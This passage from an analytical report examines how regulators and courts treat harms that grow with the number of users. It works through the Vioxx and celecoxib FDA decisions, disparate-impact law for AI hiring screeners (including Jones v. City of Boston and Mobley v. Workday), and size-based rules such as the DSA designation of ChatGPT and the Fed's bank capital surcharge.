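Graham first estimated that rofecoxib had contributed to 27,785 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. The estimate covered 92.8 million prescriptions from 1999 to 2003, according to PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004). Graham had compared patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan in California, who took rofecoxib with those who took celecoxib, a rival drug sold as Celebrex.

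At the Senate hearing, Graham called that figure extremely conservative and gave a range of 88,000 to 139,000, later rounded up to 140,000. The new range used the relative risks from Merck's own trials:

| Assumption | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 92.8 million | 106.7 million |
| Relative risk at the standard dose | 1.5, compared with celecoxib | 2, compared with a placebo |
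| Relative risk at the high dose | 3.7, compared with celecoxib | 5, compared with naproxen |
| Excess cases | 27,785 | 88,000 to 140,000 |

About 18 percent of the prescriptions were for the high dose. With that mix, the new relative risks raise the excess per patient by around 70 percent, and the additional prescriptions raise the total by another 15 percent. Together, these changes would bring the first estimate to only about 55,000. Most of the remaining increase probably comes from a higher background rate, meaning the rate of heart attacks patients would have had anyway. The second estimate was based on a rate of 7.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 patient-years from other studies, while the Kaiser patients had about 3.5 serious cardiac events per 1,000. A higher rate was reasonable because rofecoxib patients were older than most people taking NSAIDs.

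The two estimates also measure different things. The first is roughly the number of cases the country would have avoided if everyone on rofecoxib had taken celecoxib instead. The second is closer to the number it would have avoided if patients on the standard dose had taken nothing.

Graham's superiors had objected to the study before the totals became public. They called the results "too preliminary", according to California Healthline's *FDA Officials Delayed, Discounted Study on Safety Risks of Vioxx*. KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says* reports that John Jenkins, who ran the FDA's office of new drugs, thought the conclusion about high doses was too strong. He suggested saying that the studies "suggest an increased risk" for doctors to consider. Topol, a cardiologist outside the agency, estimated up to 160,000 heart attacks and strokes,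 more than Graham had.

The larger estimate relies on an imprecise relative risk of 5, which comes from only 24 heart attacks and has a confidence interval of 1.68 to 20.13. The estimate would be too high if the risk took 18 months to appear, because many people took the drug for less time than that. Graham said that 30 to 40 percent of the victims probably died, but the trials could not show this, since deaths in each trial were about equal in both groups.

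Even so, the total was probably large. Graham's figures imply about 7.3 million patient-years of use. The same calculation still gives about 16,000 excess cases with the lower background rate and both relative risks at the bottom of their confidence intervals.

Graham told the senators that the larger range was like 500 to 900 airliners falling from the sky. By the same multiplication, VIGOR's rates imply about 58,000 fewer serious gastrointestinal events over 7.3 million patient-years, so the benefits also grew with use. Defenders of chatbots say the same of their products. The 58,000 figure is a high estimate of rofecoxib's benefit, because it assumes that everyone would otherwise have taken naproxen without anything to protect the stomach.

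### The benefit and risk for one patient

Psaty compared rofecoxib's gastrointestinal benefit with its heart risk without using the number of people exposed. Among 1,000 patients like those in VIGOR, a year of rofecoxib instead of naproxen would mean 24 fewer gastrointestinal events, about eight of them serious, and six more heart attacks. Psaty said that patients usually recover fully from a gastrointestinal event, while about a quarter of heart attacks are fatal. Some doctors had already concluded from VIGOR that the benefit wasn't worth the risk, and a Seattle health plan declined to put the drug on its approved list.

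The balance was worse for many of the people who took rofecoxib outside the trial. VIGOR excluded anyone who had recently had a heart attack or needed aspirin, but in one later study 42 percent of rofecoxib users had a history of major cardiovascular disease. Naproxen users in that study had heart attacks at about eight times the rate of those in VIGOR. If rofecoxib also multiplied their risk by five, 1,000 such patients would have about 47 extra heart attacks a year, nearly twice the number of gastrointestinal events avoided. Wide use therefore worsened the average balance by bringing in patients at higher risk, but those patients would have faced the same danger if only a few of them had taken the drug.

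### What the FDA decided in 2005

In February 2005 an FDA advisory panel met for three days to consider rofecoxib, celecoxib and a third COX-2 drug, valdecoxib, which Pfizer sold as Bextra. The panel voted 31 to 1 that celecoxib's balance of benefit and risk supported keeping it on the market, and 17 to 13, with two abstentions, that valdecoxib's did. A narrow majority also supported marketing rofecoxib. According to Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, the panel would have recommended withdrawing both valdecoxib and rofecoxib without the votes of members who had worked for the companies.

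The FDA set out its reasoning that April. Jenkins and Seligman (2005), in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, concluded that all three drugs increased cardiovascular risk, but that the evidence didn't show they were worse than the older NSAIDs. They recommended that every prescription NSAID carry a prominent boxed warning, that celecoxib stay on sale, and that Pfizer withdraw valdecoxib.

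They wrote that valdecoxib's heart risk alone would not have justified its withdrawal. It also caused rare, sometimes fatal skin reactions, and no study had shown any advantage over the more than 20 other NSAIDs available. Merck had already withdrawn rofecoxib, so the FDA had nothing to decide unless the company asked to sell it again. Rofecoxib's withdrawal therefore did not reflect an FDA ruling that the drug's risk was too high for its number of users.

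### What the number of patients changed

Jenkins and Seligman wrote of an "urgent public health need" for decisions because the harms were serious and a very large number of people took NSAIDs for chronic pain. The FDA couldn't wait years for studies that nobody had started.

Wide use did little to reveal the harm. Heart attacks are common, so when a patient has one, a doctor rarely has reason to suspect a drug. At APPROVe's rates, a doctor with 50 patients like those in the trial would expect about 0.4 clotting events a year without rofecoxib and 0.8 with it. Jenkins and Seligman considered small increases in common problems impossible to detect from the reports that doctors and patients send in. They also didn't accept decades of sales as evidence that the older NSAIDs were safe. But seven reported deaths from valdecoxib's skin reactions strongly influenced their decision, because such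 reactions are so rare that doctors notice them.

The expected total was central to Graham's case. In a memorandum reprinted in *Drug Recalls*, Graham wrote that the effect on the population was great "because of the widespread exposure to the drug". Graham also told the Senate that heart attacks are common. This matters because the trials measured relative risk, and the same relative increase adds more cases when the event is already common. Doubling a risk of one in a million a year adds one case per million patient-years, while doubling APPROVe's background rate adds 7,800.

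Jenkins and Seligman didn't use Graham's totals or name a number of heart attacks beyond which a drug had to be withdrawn. They also didn't suggest that celecoxib's acceptability depended on how many people used it.

Graham also objected to the standard of proof. He told the senators that the FDA in practice treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95 percent certainty that it wasn't, which he compared to leaving an umbrella at home unless the chance of rain was at least 95 percent. The expected harm from waiting for better evidence grows with the number of users. If there is an even chance that a drug causes 7,200 extra events per million patient-years, waiting a year means an expected 36 extra events among 10,000 users and 7,200 among 2 million. But withdrawing a good drug by mistake also does more harm when more people depend on it, and Jenkins and Seligman warned about that error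 too.

The case for earlier and larger trials is stronger, because a trial costs the same however many people later take the drug. Psaty recommended starting large, long-term trials as early as possible for medicines that many people will take for years, since even a small increase in risk could harm tens of thousands. As with the CV screener, wide use is a reason to spend more on finding a small risk, but how large a risk to accept is a separate question.

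### Why celecoxib stayed

Celecoxib stayed on the market, so regulators were not removing every widely used drug with a raised risk. *Cardiovascular risk associated with celecoxib in a clinical trial* (2005) describes a trial in 2,035 patients with a history of bowel tumors. Patients who took 200 mg twice a day had 2.5 times the placebo group's rate of cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke, and those who took 400 mg twice a day had 3.4 times the placebo rate. Both ratios are higher than rofecoxib's in APPROVe, though the trials counted slightly different events.

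Other trials of celecoxib had different results. In a nearly identical one, patients who took 400 mg once a day had 1.1 times the placebo rate, and a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients found no difference between celecoxib and two older NSAIDs. Rofecoxib's results were inconsistent too, since long trials in people with early Alzheimer's disease hadn't confirmed the increase seen in APPROVe. Jenkins and Seligman thought the data couldn't support ranking the COX-2 drugs by heart risk. They judged that celecoxib's benefits outweighed its risks "in properly selected and informed patients".

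Public Citizen's *Petition to Withdraw Celecoxib & Valdecoxib* argued that evidence of harm to the heart was growing for both drugs, while neither had reduced serious stomach problems compared with older NSAIDs. The second point had some force, because only rofecoxib had been shown to cause less serious bleeding than an older NSAID. Its withdrawal removed the COX-2 drug with the best-proven benefit and left one without that proof on the market. The FDA relied partly on the widespread but untested belief that different patients do better on different NSAIDs.

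Jenkins and Seligman also asked for a long trial comparing celecoxib with naproxen and other drugs. Researchers ran such a trial, PRECISION, and published the results in 2016. They assigned about 24,000 arthritis patients at increased cardiovascular risk to take celecoxib, naproxen or ibuprofen. Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke affected 2.3 percent of the celecoxib group, 2.5 percent of the naproxen group and 2.7 percent of the ibuprofen group. At moderate doses, celecoxib looked no worse than the older drugs, which supports the FDA's refusal to single it out. But more than two-thirds of the patients stopped taking their assigned drug, which can hide a difference, and the trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show that any of the three was safe for the heart.

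### Which views the decisions support

The FDA's reasoning mostly supports comparing harm with benefit and a product with its alternatives. Valdecoxib failed both comparisons because it had an extra danger, no proven advantage and many substitutes. The FDA's reference to informed patients also fits the ex ante view that a risk is acceptable if the person who bears it can expect to gain overall.

Graham came closer to arguing for a cap on total harm when he compared the deaths to airliner crashes, but he also relied on safer alternatives being available and never proposed an acceptable number of deaths. The warning on all NSAIDs resembles the worry about shared errors. Jenkins and Seligman wanted doctors to know that switching from a COX-2 drug to an older NSAID might not reduce the heart risk, much as switching to another company's AI model may not remove a bias.

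### Where the comparison with AI models is weak

An arthritis patient takes a drug for her own relief and can stop if she decides the risk is too high. A job applicant screened by a biased model gets no such benefit and usually can't opt out, so the FDA's tolerance of celecoxib's risk is a poor guide to what an employer may impose on her. It is a better guide for an AI health assistant, since people use one for their own benefit and can stop.

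Heart attacks are also severe, and doctors can confirm them. In APPROVe, 72 patients with confirmed events were enough to show a difference between the groups. Researchers could similarly count lost job offers, but a chatbot that slightly shifts people's opinions leaves no comparable event to count. However, an auditor can test a model on thousands of invented CVs without putting anyone at risk, whereas Merck could learn about rofecoxib's long-term effects only by studying people who took it.

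Finally, Merck could warn patients, limit the dose or stop selling rofecoxib, but it couldn't change the drug to make it safer. Graham wanted the FDA to ban the high dose. An AI developer can often retrain a model to reduce a tendency without losing the model's benefits, so a tendency can be too large even in a model that is well worth keeping.

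## When a real but small disparity is unlawful

An American employer can lose a discrimination case over a useful hiring test if another test would work as well and disadvantage a protected group less. Courts disagree about how large the disadvantage must be before anyone can sue. For a mild tendency in a widely used model, their two main measures can lead to opposite conclusions because only one depends on the number of applicants.

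### The steps of a claim

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Courts at first applied it only to employers who discriminated on purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court extended it to disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever the intent. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. Tobia, in *Disparate Statistics*, describes three stages:

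1. The plaintiff identifies a practice, such as the use of a CV screener, and shows that it causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would meet its needs with less disparity.

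At the first stage, the disparity doesn't have to be unfair. The screener's 1-point gap was between equally qualified people, but a court usually starts with the pass rates of everyone who applied. An employer may therefore have to justify using a screener even if it accurately measures a skill that is slightly more common in one group.

### The four-fifths rule and the count of standard deviations

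The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the four-fifths rule with other federal agencies in 1978. Under the rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 20 percent of white applicants and 14 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.7 and the employer fails the test. The agencies' guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. For example, a smaller difference can still count as evidence of disparate impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms".

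A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would be unlikely to produce it. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court wrote that a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" between the expected and actual numbers would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. The Court used the same measure that year in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, a case about teacher hiring. Most federal courts now use a threshold of 1.96 standard deviations (statisticians call this unit the standard error). If both groups had the same prospects, chance alone would produce a gap larger than that about 5 percent of the time.

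Suppose a screener passes 50 percent of one group and 49 percent of another. The ratio is 0.98, so the employer satisfies the four-fifths rule at any volume. For pass rates near 50 percent, with *n* applicants in each group,

gap in standard errors ≈ gap × √(2*n*)

| Applicants in each group | Ratio of pass rates | 1-point gap, in standard errors | Smallest gap that reaches 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
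| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.4 | 4.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 1.4 | 1.4 points |
| 1 million | 0.98 | 14 | 0.14 points |
| 100 million | 0.98 | 141 | 0.014 points |

The 1-point gap becomes statistically significant at about 19,200 applicants in each group. With very few applicants, the tests can disagree the other way, and a gap can fail the ratio test without being statistically significant. If an employer passes 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.7, but the gap is only about one standard error.

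### Boston's hair test

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, faced this disagreement in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). The Boston Police Department tested officers' and cadets' hair for cocaine every year and fired those who tested positive unless they accepted rehabilitation and an unpaid suspension. Ten Black plaintiffs, most of them former officers, denied using cocaine. They argued that the test gave false positives because cocaine in the environment binds more readily to the type of hair common among Black people. The department's experts disputed this.

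| Year | Black officers and cadets: positive / tested | White officers and cadets: positive / tested | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 15 / 521 | 10 / 1,491 | 3.43 |
| 2000 | 4 / 537 | 3 / 1,467 | 1.35 |
| 2001 | 3 / 530 | 3 / 1,404 | 0.81 |
| 2002 | 15 / 532 | 4 / 1,375 | 4.41 |
| 2003 | 6 / 529 | 3 / 1,260 | 2.01 |
| 2004 | 4 / 522 | 4 / 1,260 | 1.92 |
| 2005 | 3 / 529 | 1 / 1,289 | 1.43 |
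| 2006 | 5 / 522 | 2 / 1,289 | 1.95 |
| All years | 55 / 4,222 | 30 / 10,835 | 7.14 |

Over the eight years, 1.3 percent of the tests on Black officers and cadets were positive, compared with just under 0.3 percent of those on their white colleagues. If Black officers and cadets had tested positive at the white rate, they would have had about 12 positive tests instead of 55. The disparity reached 1.96 standard deviations in only three of the years, but it was far above that level for all eight years combined.

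The gap was 1 percentage point, but Black officers were almost five times as likely to test positive. Whether the department meets the four-fifths rule depends on which rate is compared. If the "selection rate" is the share who passed the test, the ratio is 0.99 and the department easily complies. If it is the share who failed, the ratio is 0.21, well below the required 0.8.

The department used pass rates. It argued that a disparity must have practical significance, or be large enough to matter, even if chance is ruled out. The trial judge agreed, but the First Circuit reversed.

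The appeals judges acknowledged some good reasons for requiring a disparity to reach a minimum size. The EEOC's guidelines support this, and a disparity that only a statistician would notice is unlikely to conceal deliberate discrimination. It can also be hard to tell whether a replacement would reduce an already small gap. But the judges knew of no accepted way to measure practical significance, so they expected courts to apply the requirement unpredictably.

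They also showed how badly the four-fifths rule can work. Suppose a department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers has a policy that leads it to fire 90 Black officers and no white ones. It keeps 82 percent of its Black officers and all its white ones, so the ratio is 0.82 and the policy complies. But if the department gives raises to 12 white officers and 3 Black ones, the ratio is 0.6 and the raises fail the rule, even though they affect far fewer people, and much less severely.

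The judges thought practical significance also depends on how severely people are harmed. A small increase in a drug's mild side effects might be acceptable when the same increase in deaths would not be. Similarly, they considered it more serious to label officers as drug users and fire them than to give them a lower score on one part of a promotion test. Neither the four-fifths rule nor a count of standard deviations measures severity.

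### Courts that want a larger gap

Other courts have dismissed larger differences. In *Frazier v. Garrison I.S.D.* (1993), a case against a Texas school district, the Fifth Circuit called a 4.5 percent difference in selection rates trivial. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the Second Circuit found that a statistically significant disparity did not show disparate impact because it was "of limited magnitude".

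*Big Enough to Matter* (Ko, 2016) counts six federal appeals courts that required practical significance at the first stage, three that rejected the requirement and three that had no clear precedent. Tobia cites this count. Ko argues against the requirement, while Stenger (2015) argues for it in *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston*.

Eissenstat (2016), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, sides with Stenger because large samples can make very small disparities statistically significant, and employers may have to spend a lot of time and money looking for them. The Supreme Court has also written of "gross" disparities in *Hazelwood* and "sufficiently substantial" ones in a later case. Eissenstat proposes a 10 percent rule as a more uniform measure. Pass rates of 50 and 49 percent differ by well under 10 percent, whether measured in points or as a ratio.

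The worry about large samples is more serious for AI models than it was for police departments. With 100 million applicants in each group, a difference of 0.014 percentage points is statistically significant. Hardly any two groups have qualifications that similar, so nearly every screener used on that scale would show a significant disparity even if its developer had removed all bias. Maatman and Riley, lawyers who wrote about the Boston ruling from the employers' side, warned that it would let plaintiffs pursue "practically meaningless" disparities. But those plaintiffs would still have to get through the later stages of the claim.

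Tobia points out that courts use "practical significance" to ask both whether the statistics are good evidence of a real disparity (confidence) and whether a real disparity is large enough to matter legally (magnitude). Tobia thinks courts should consider confidence throughout a case, but shouldn't reject a claim because the disparity is small, or an alternative because the improvement is small. They may consider magnitude when an employer defends its practice as necessary.

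The distinction makes the disagreement between courts look smaller. Tobia suggests that some of the six courts, including the Second Circuit in *Waisome*, may have been asking about confidence. Ko reaches Tobia's conclusion about the first stage by different reasoning, but doesn't separate the two questions.

### Easier to prove is not the same as worse

High volume mostly helps establish whether a disparity is real. The First Circuit gives the example of a coin that lands on tails in 50.1 percent of a million flips, which is statistically significant but amounts to only one extra tail per thousand flips. More flips would increase our confidence that the coin is biased without changing the size of the bias.

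The same is true of the screener. When its volume rises 100-fold, the gap becomes ten times as large in standard errors, while each applicant's added risk stays the same. Total harm does rise 100-fold, but a significance test doesn't measure that. These two cases show how far proof and harm can come apart:

| | Small employer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in each group | 500 | 1 million |
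| Gap | 5 points | 0.2 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Lost passes | 25 | 2,000 |

The small employer's applicants each face 25 times as much added risk, but only the large developer's gap is statistically significant. A court that relied on significance alone would in effect set a stricter limit for higher volumes, because the smallest provable gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of volume. The same square root came from the cost of repairs in the earlier cost model, but here it arises only because higher volume provides better evidence, so it is a poor reason to think the large developer has done something worse.

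A large number of results can also make a gap look more certain than it is when the same people appear in the data many times. The formula assumes independent results, but someone who sends one CV to ten employers may get much the same score each time. Suppose the million applications in each group come from 100,000 people who each apply ten times, and the correlation between one person's results is 0.5. A 1-point gap would then be about 6 standard errors instead of 14. Boston made a similar objection, because many officers took the hair test every year, but the First Circuit said the city had raised it too late and had not developed it enough.

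### Whether business necessity can replace a size threshold

The Boston judges were willing to do without a size threshold partly because they expected two other requirements to stop most trivial cases. One was statistical significance, since proving a small disparity takes a large sample, which plaintiffs often don't have. A widely used AI model removes most of that protection because it can produce millions of results.

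The other was the employer's defense and the search for an alternative. To defend a practice, an employer has to show that it measures something important to the job and that its results are "predictive of or significantly correlated with" that thing. This test separates useful practices from useless ones, whatever the size of the gap. A screener that reliably finds good workers might be lawful despite a gap of 10 points, while one that ranks people by an irrelevant detail could be unlawful with any gap the plaintiff can prove. If a practice serves no sufficient need, the First Circuit asked, "why retain it merely because the number of people harmed is small?"

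The size of the disparity matters more when the plaintiff proposes an alternative. The First Circuit required plaintiffs who rely on large samples to show, with equal statistical confidence, that the alternative would produce a smaller disparity. Suppose an alternative screener would halve the gap, and researchers test the two screeners on separate sets of applicants. For the improvement to reach 1.96 standard errors, they need about 1,500 people from each group per screener if the original gap is 10 points, and about 154,000 if it is 1 point. The larger number is eight times what they needed to prove the 1-point gap itself.

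That would have been nearly impossible in a police department, but it is feasible for a model. An auditor can also run both versions on the same CVs, and usually needs far fewer CVs that way. The defense therefore partly functions as a size threshold for ordinary employers, but much less so for large AI developers.

This may be a better way to treat a mild tendency than a fixed minimum, because it focuses on whether someone can reduce the gap without making the tool less useful. If courts count cost when they judge an alternative, volume is relevant for a good reason, because a large developer can spread the cost of a repair over more decisions. An employer could reply that going back to its recruiters is no alternative if they are more biased than the screener.

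The disadvantage is that such cases are long and expensive. The Boston plaintiffs sued in 2005. In 2016 the First Circuit ruled that the hair test was "indisputably" job-related, according to NT Lakis' *Hair Testing Ruling by First Circuit Illustrates Challenge of Defending Selection Practice*. It still left a jury to decide whether the department should have used random urine tests afterward to detect false positives. A size threshold would have ended the case years earlier, but then nobody would have had to consider whether urine tests could have saved some officers' jobs.

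### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing these cases. In an executive order signed on April 23, 2025, President Trump told the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, went further and called the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional. It argued that they push employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, the law covers only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes three changes that the office wants:

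- Employers would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.
- Plaintiffs would need stronger proof that the practice itself caused the disparity.
- Any alternative would have to serve the employer's purpose equally well.

Volume would hardly matter under this reading. A mild, unintended tendency is poor evidence of intentional discrimination, however many people it affects, and almost any working screener is helpful for something. The Supreme Court lightened the employer's burden in a similar way in 1989, but Congress restored the older standard two years later.

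The opinion doesn't change Title VII. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims remain. Former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, presumably because a company that relies on it can still lose in court.

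In July the EEOC voted to propose ending the reports that employers file on the makeup of their workforces, which could make gaps harder to find. In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases too. By late October the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Even if the four-fifths rule disappears with the guidelines, courts can still use statistical significance, which never depended on them.

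### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, one of the largest suppliers of hiring software, in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI tools and that all of them rejected him, some within hours. The judge rejected the claims that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims proceed, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

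The choice of defendant can determine whether a small gap is provable. Suppose 10,000 employers use the same screener, and each assesses 10,000 people from each of two groups. A 1-point gap is 1.4 standard errors at any one employer, so each could plausibly blame chance, but it is 141 standard errors across all the employers combined.

Workday denies that its customers can be combined like this. It says each employer chooses and configures its own features and decides whom to reject. In a provisional ruling in May 2025, the judge treated the screening system as a "unified policy" and allowed applicants to join a nationwide age discrimination claim, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. More than 15,000 people have joined.

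In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify broader classes, including for race and sex. They cited testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024. That figure counts applications whether or not Workday's AI assessed them, since employers can leave the challenged features off.

On November 10 Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyze age because the data didn't include it. Workday also says applicants report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that turned on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

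If Workday is right about the last point, something other than its AI may explain the rejections. But this kind of comparison would easily miss a 1-point gap, since most applicants get rejected either way. The judge has scheduled a hearing for March 9, 2027, and hasn't decided whether the tools disadvantage anyone. If she breaks up the group, the applicants would have to sue separately. They could still use statistics about everyone the tools assessed, but few could afford the experts.

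### State and local rules

States and cities can keep their own rules whatever the federal agencies do. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims since October 1, 2026. The bar applies however many applicants an employer has.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias and to publish a summary of the results. Employers can be fined up to $1,500 per day for each violation. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's, as under the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum ratio. A tool with pass rates of 50 and 49 percent would have a ratio of 0.98 at any volume, so an applicant couldn't learn from the ratio how many people the tool had assessed.

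## Whether legal duties should rise with size

In discrimination law, volume matters mainly because it makes a gap easier to prove. In other fields, including online platforms, banking and now AI, lawmakers have made size itself a reason for stricter rules. Most of these rules require the largest companies to look harder for problems and report what they find. The rule for the largest American banks goes further by requiring a lower chance of failure from banks whose failure would do more damage.

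### The 45 million line for platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the EU's population. The European Commission can adjust the figure if the population changes. According to the act's preamble, very large platforms can cause risks that differ in scope and impact from those of smaller ones, which McKenna and Hartzog would call "scale is different".

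A company above the threshold has to assess, at least once a year, how its service might spread illegal content or harm things like fundamental rights, elections and users' health. It must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds, pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

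The act sets no limit on how much harm a service may do. Companies have to consider how severe and how probable each risk is, and the preamble suggests they also consider how many people it could affect and how hard it would be to reverse. These factors are nearly enough to estimate aggregate harm, but companies don't have to multiply them together. The act also has only one size threshold, so a service with 450 million users has the same list of duties as one with 45 million, although a "proportionate" measure might be more demanding for the larger service.

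### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission put ChatGPT in this tier, along with Reddit and Roblox (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to enter the tier (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), which now has 28 services (Slaughter and May, 2026, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). An official statement quoted by Search Engine Journal gave the three services' "large impact on our citizens and society" as the reason for closer scrutiny. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so the extra duties have not yet begun.

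The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, and the user count covers only people who use its search function. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) gives OpenAI's October 2025 figure as 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. The monthly average for the six months to March 2026 was 159.1 million, about three and a half times the threshold.

It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people use ChatGPT as a chatbot, often without any web search. The Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging, and it could similarly leave out ChatGPT's chat function. But OpenAI also has to assess risks from "related systems", which Vermeulen and Lemoine think may include the chat function.

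This distinction is awkward for a mild tendency. Suppose ChatGPT describes one company slightly too favorably because of its training. It could do so both when it searches the web and when it answers from memory, but OpenAI might have to assess the tendency only in the first case.

The threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU also separates ChatGPT from smaller rivals with similar faults. Claude had 56 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, and about four in five of them would have had to be in the EU for it to reach the threshold.

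### Ten times the damage, a tenth of the probability

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before it fails. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve to set standards that grow stricter as a bank's importance to the financial system grows. In 2015 the Fed adopted a rule requiring the eight most important American banks to hold extra capital.

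The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* explains the reasoning. (A GSIB is a global systemically important bank.) A large bank's failure hurts many people who never dealt with it, so a chance of failure that would be acceptable at a smaller bank may be too high. The Fed therefore uses an "expected impact" method, which starts from

expected damage = probability of failure × damage if the bank fails

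It then requires each of the largest banks to have the same expected damage as a reference bank, one that is large but not quite large enough to be in the group. That gives

permitted probability = reference probability × (reference damage ÷ the bank's damage)

If a bank's failure would do ten times as much damage as the reference bank's, the bank must be one-tenth as likely to fail. This is the formula for a cap on total harm, with C set to the reference bank's expected damage.

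To turn a probability into an amount of capital, the Fed studied the yearly returns of the 50 largest American banks from 1987 to 2014. Larger losses were rarer, in a fairly regular way. Each additional 2.18 percentage points of capital, measured against the bank's assets after weighting them for risk, made failure about 2.7 times less likely. It follows that

surcharge = 2.18 × ln(the bank's damage ÷ reference damage)

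where ln is the natural logarithm. Twice the damage requires 1.5 points of extra capital, and ten times the damage requires 5 points.

The Fed can't observe the damage from a failure that hasn't happened, so it uses a score based on a bank's size, its links to other institutions, its complexity, its activity abroad and its reliance on short-term funding. The reference bank scores 100. These are some of the 2015 estimates, with the surcharge from the formula and the one in the final rule:

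| Bank | Score | Surcharge from the formula | Surcharge in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 857 | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| Citigroup | 714 | 4.3 points | 3.5 points |
| Bank of America | 559 | 3.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Wells Fargo | 352 | 2.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Bank of New York Mellon | 213 | 1.6 points | 1.0 point |

The rule is more lenient than the formula because the Fed grouped scores into bands and chose surcharges near the low end of the plausible range. With a 3.5-point surcharge, Citigroup's expected damage would still be over 40 percent higher than the reference bank's.

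### Weak points in the bank formula

The surcharge depends heavily on the choice of reference bank. JPMorgan's second score, based on the international method, was 473. With the Fed's chosen reference score of 130, the bank's surcharge under that method would be between 2.5 and 3.2 points. With a bank of $50 billion in assets as the reference, it would be between 9.6 and 12.4 points. The Fed considered both references plausible, and the formula doesn't determine which to use, just as the cap formula doesn't determine what C should be.

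The data also include few losses large enough to sink a giant bank, which are the ones that matter most. Government rescues prevented some losses, and banks that failed dropped out of the sample before their last and worst quarter. The Fed acknowledged these problems, but it also noted that later reforms had probably made large losses less likely, and it assumed that the errors roughly cancelled out.

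The Financial Services Forum (2025), which represents the largest American banks, has used the Fed's method to argue for less capital. It points to later rules that require those banks to hold more debt that can absorb losses. In its example, the rules reduce the probability of failure by 30 percent and the damage from a failure by 10 percent, so expected damage falls to 63 percent of what it was. Under the 2015 formula, that would justify a surcharge about 1 percentage point lower. The conclusion follows if the two percentages are right, but small changes in them would alter it considerably.

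A more basic objection is that the method ignores the good a bank does. Larger banks make more loans, just as more popular chatbots answer more questions. The Federal Reserve considered weighing all the social costs and benefits but decided against it, partly because the law required it to reduce risk and partly because it couldn't estimate them precisely enough for each bank.

Cost-benefit reasoning can still support a surcharge that rises with size, but only if the damage from a bank's failure grows faster than its size. Doubling a bank's size roughly doubles the cost of each extra percentage point of capital. If it also only doubled the damage from a failure, the cost and benefit of an extra point would rise together, and the best probability of failure would be the same at either size. The Fed has reason to think the damage grows faster, because a very large bank that has to sell its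 assets in a hurry pushes prices down further and weakens other banks that own the same assets.

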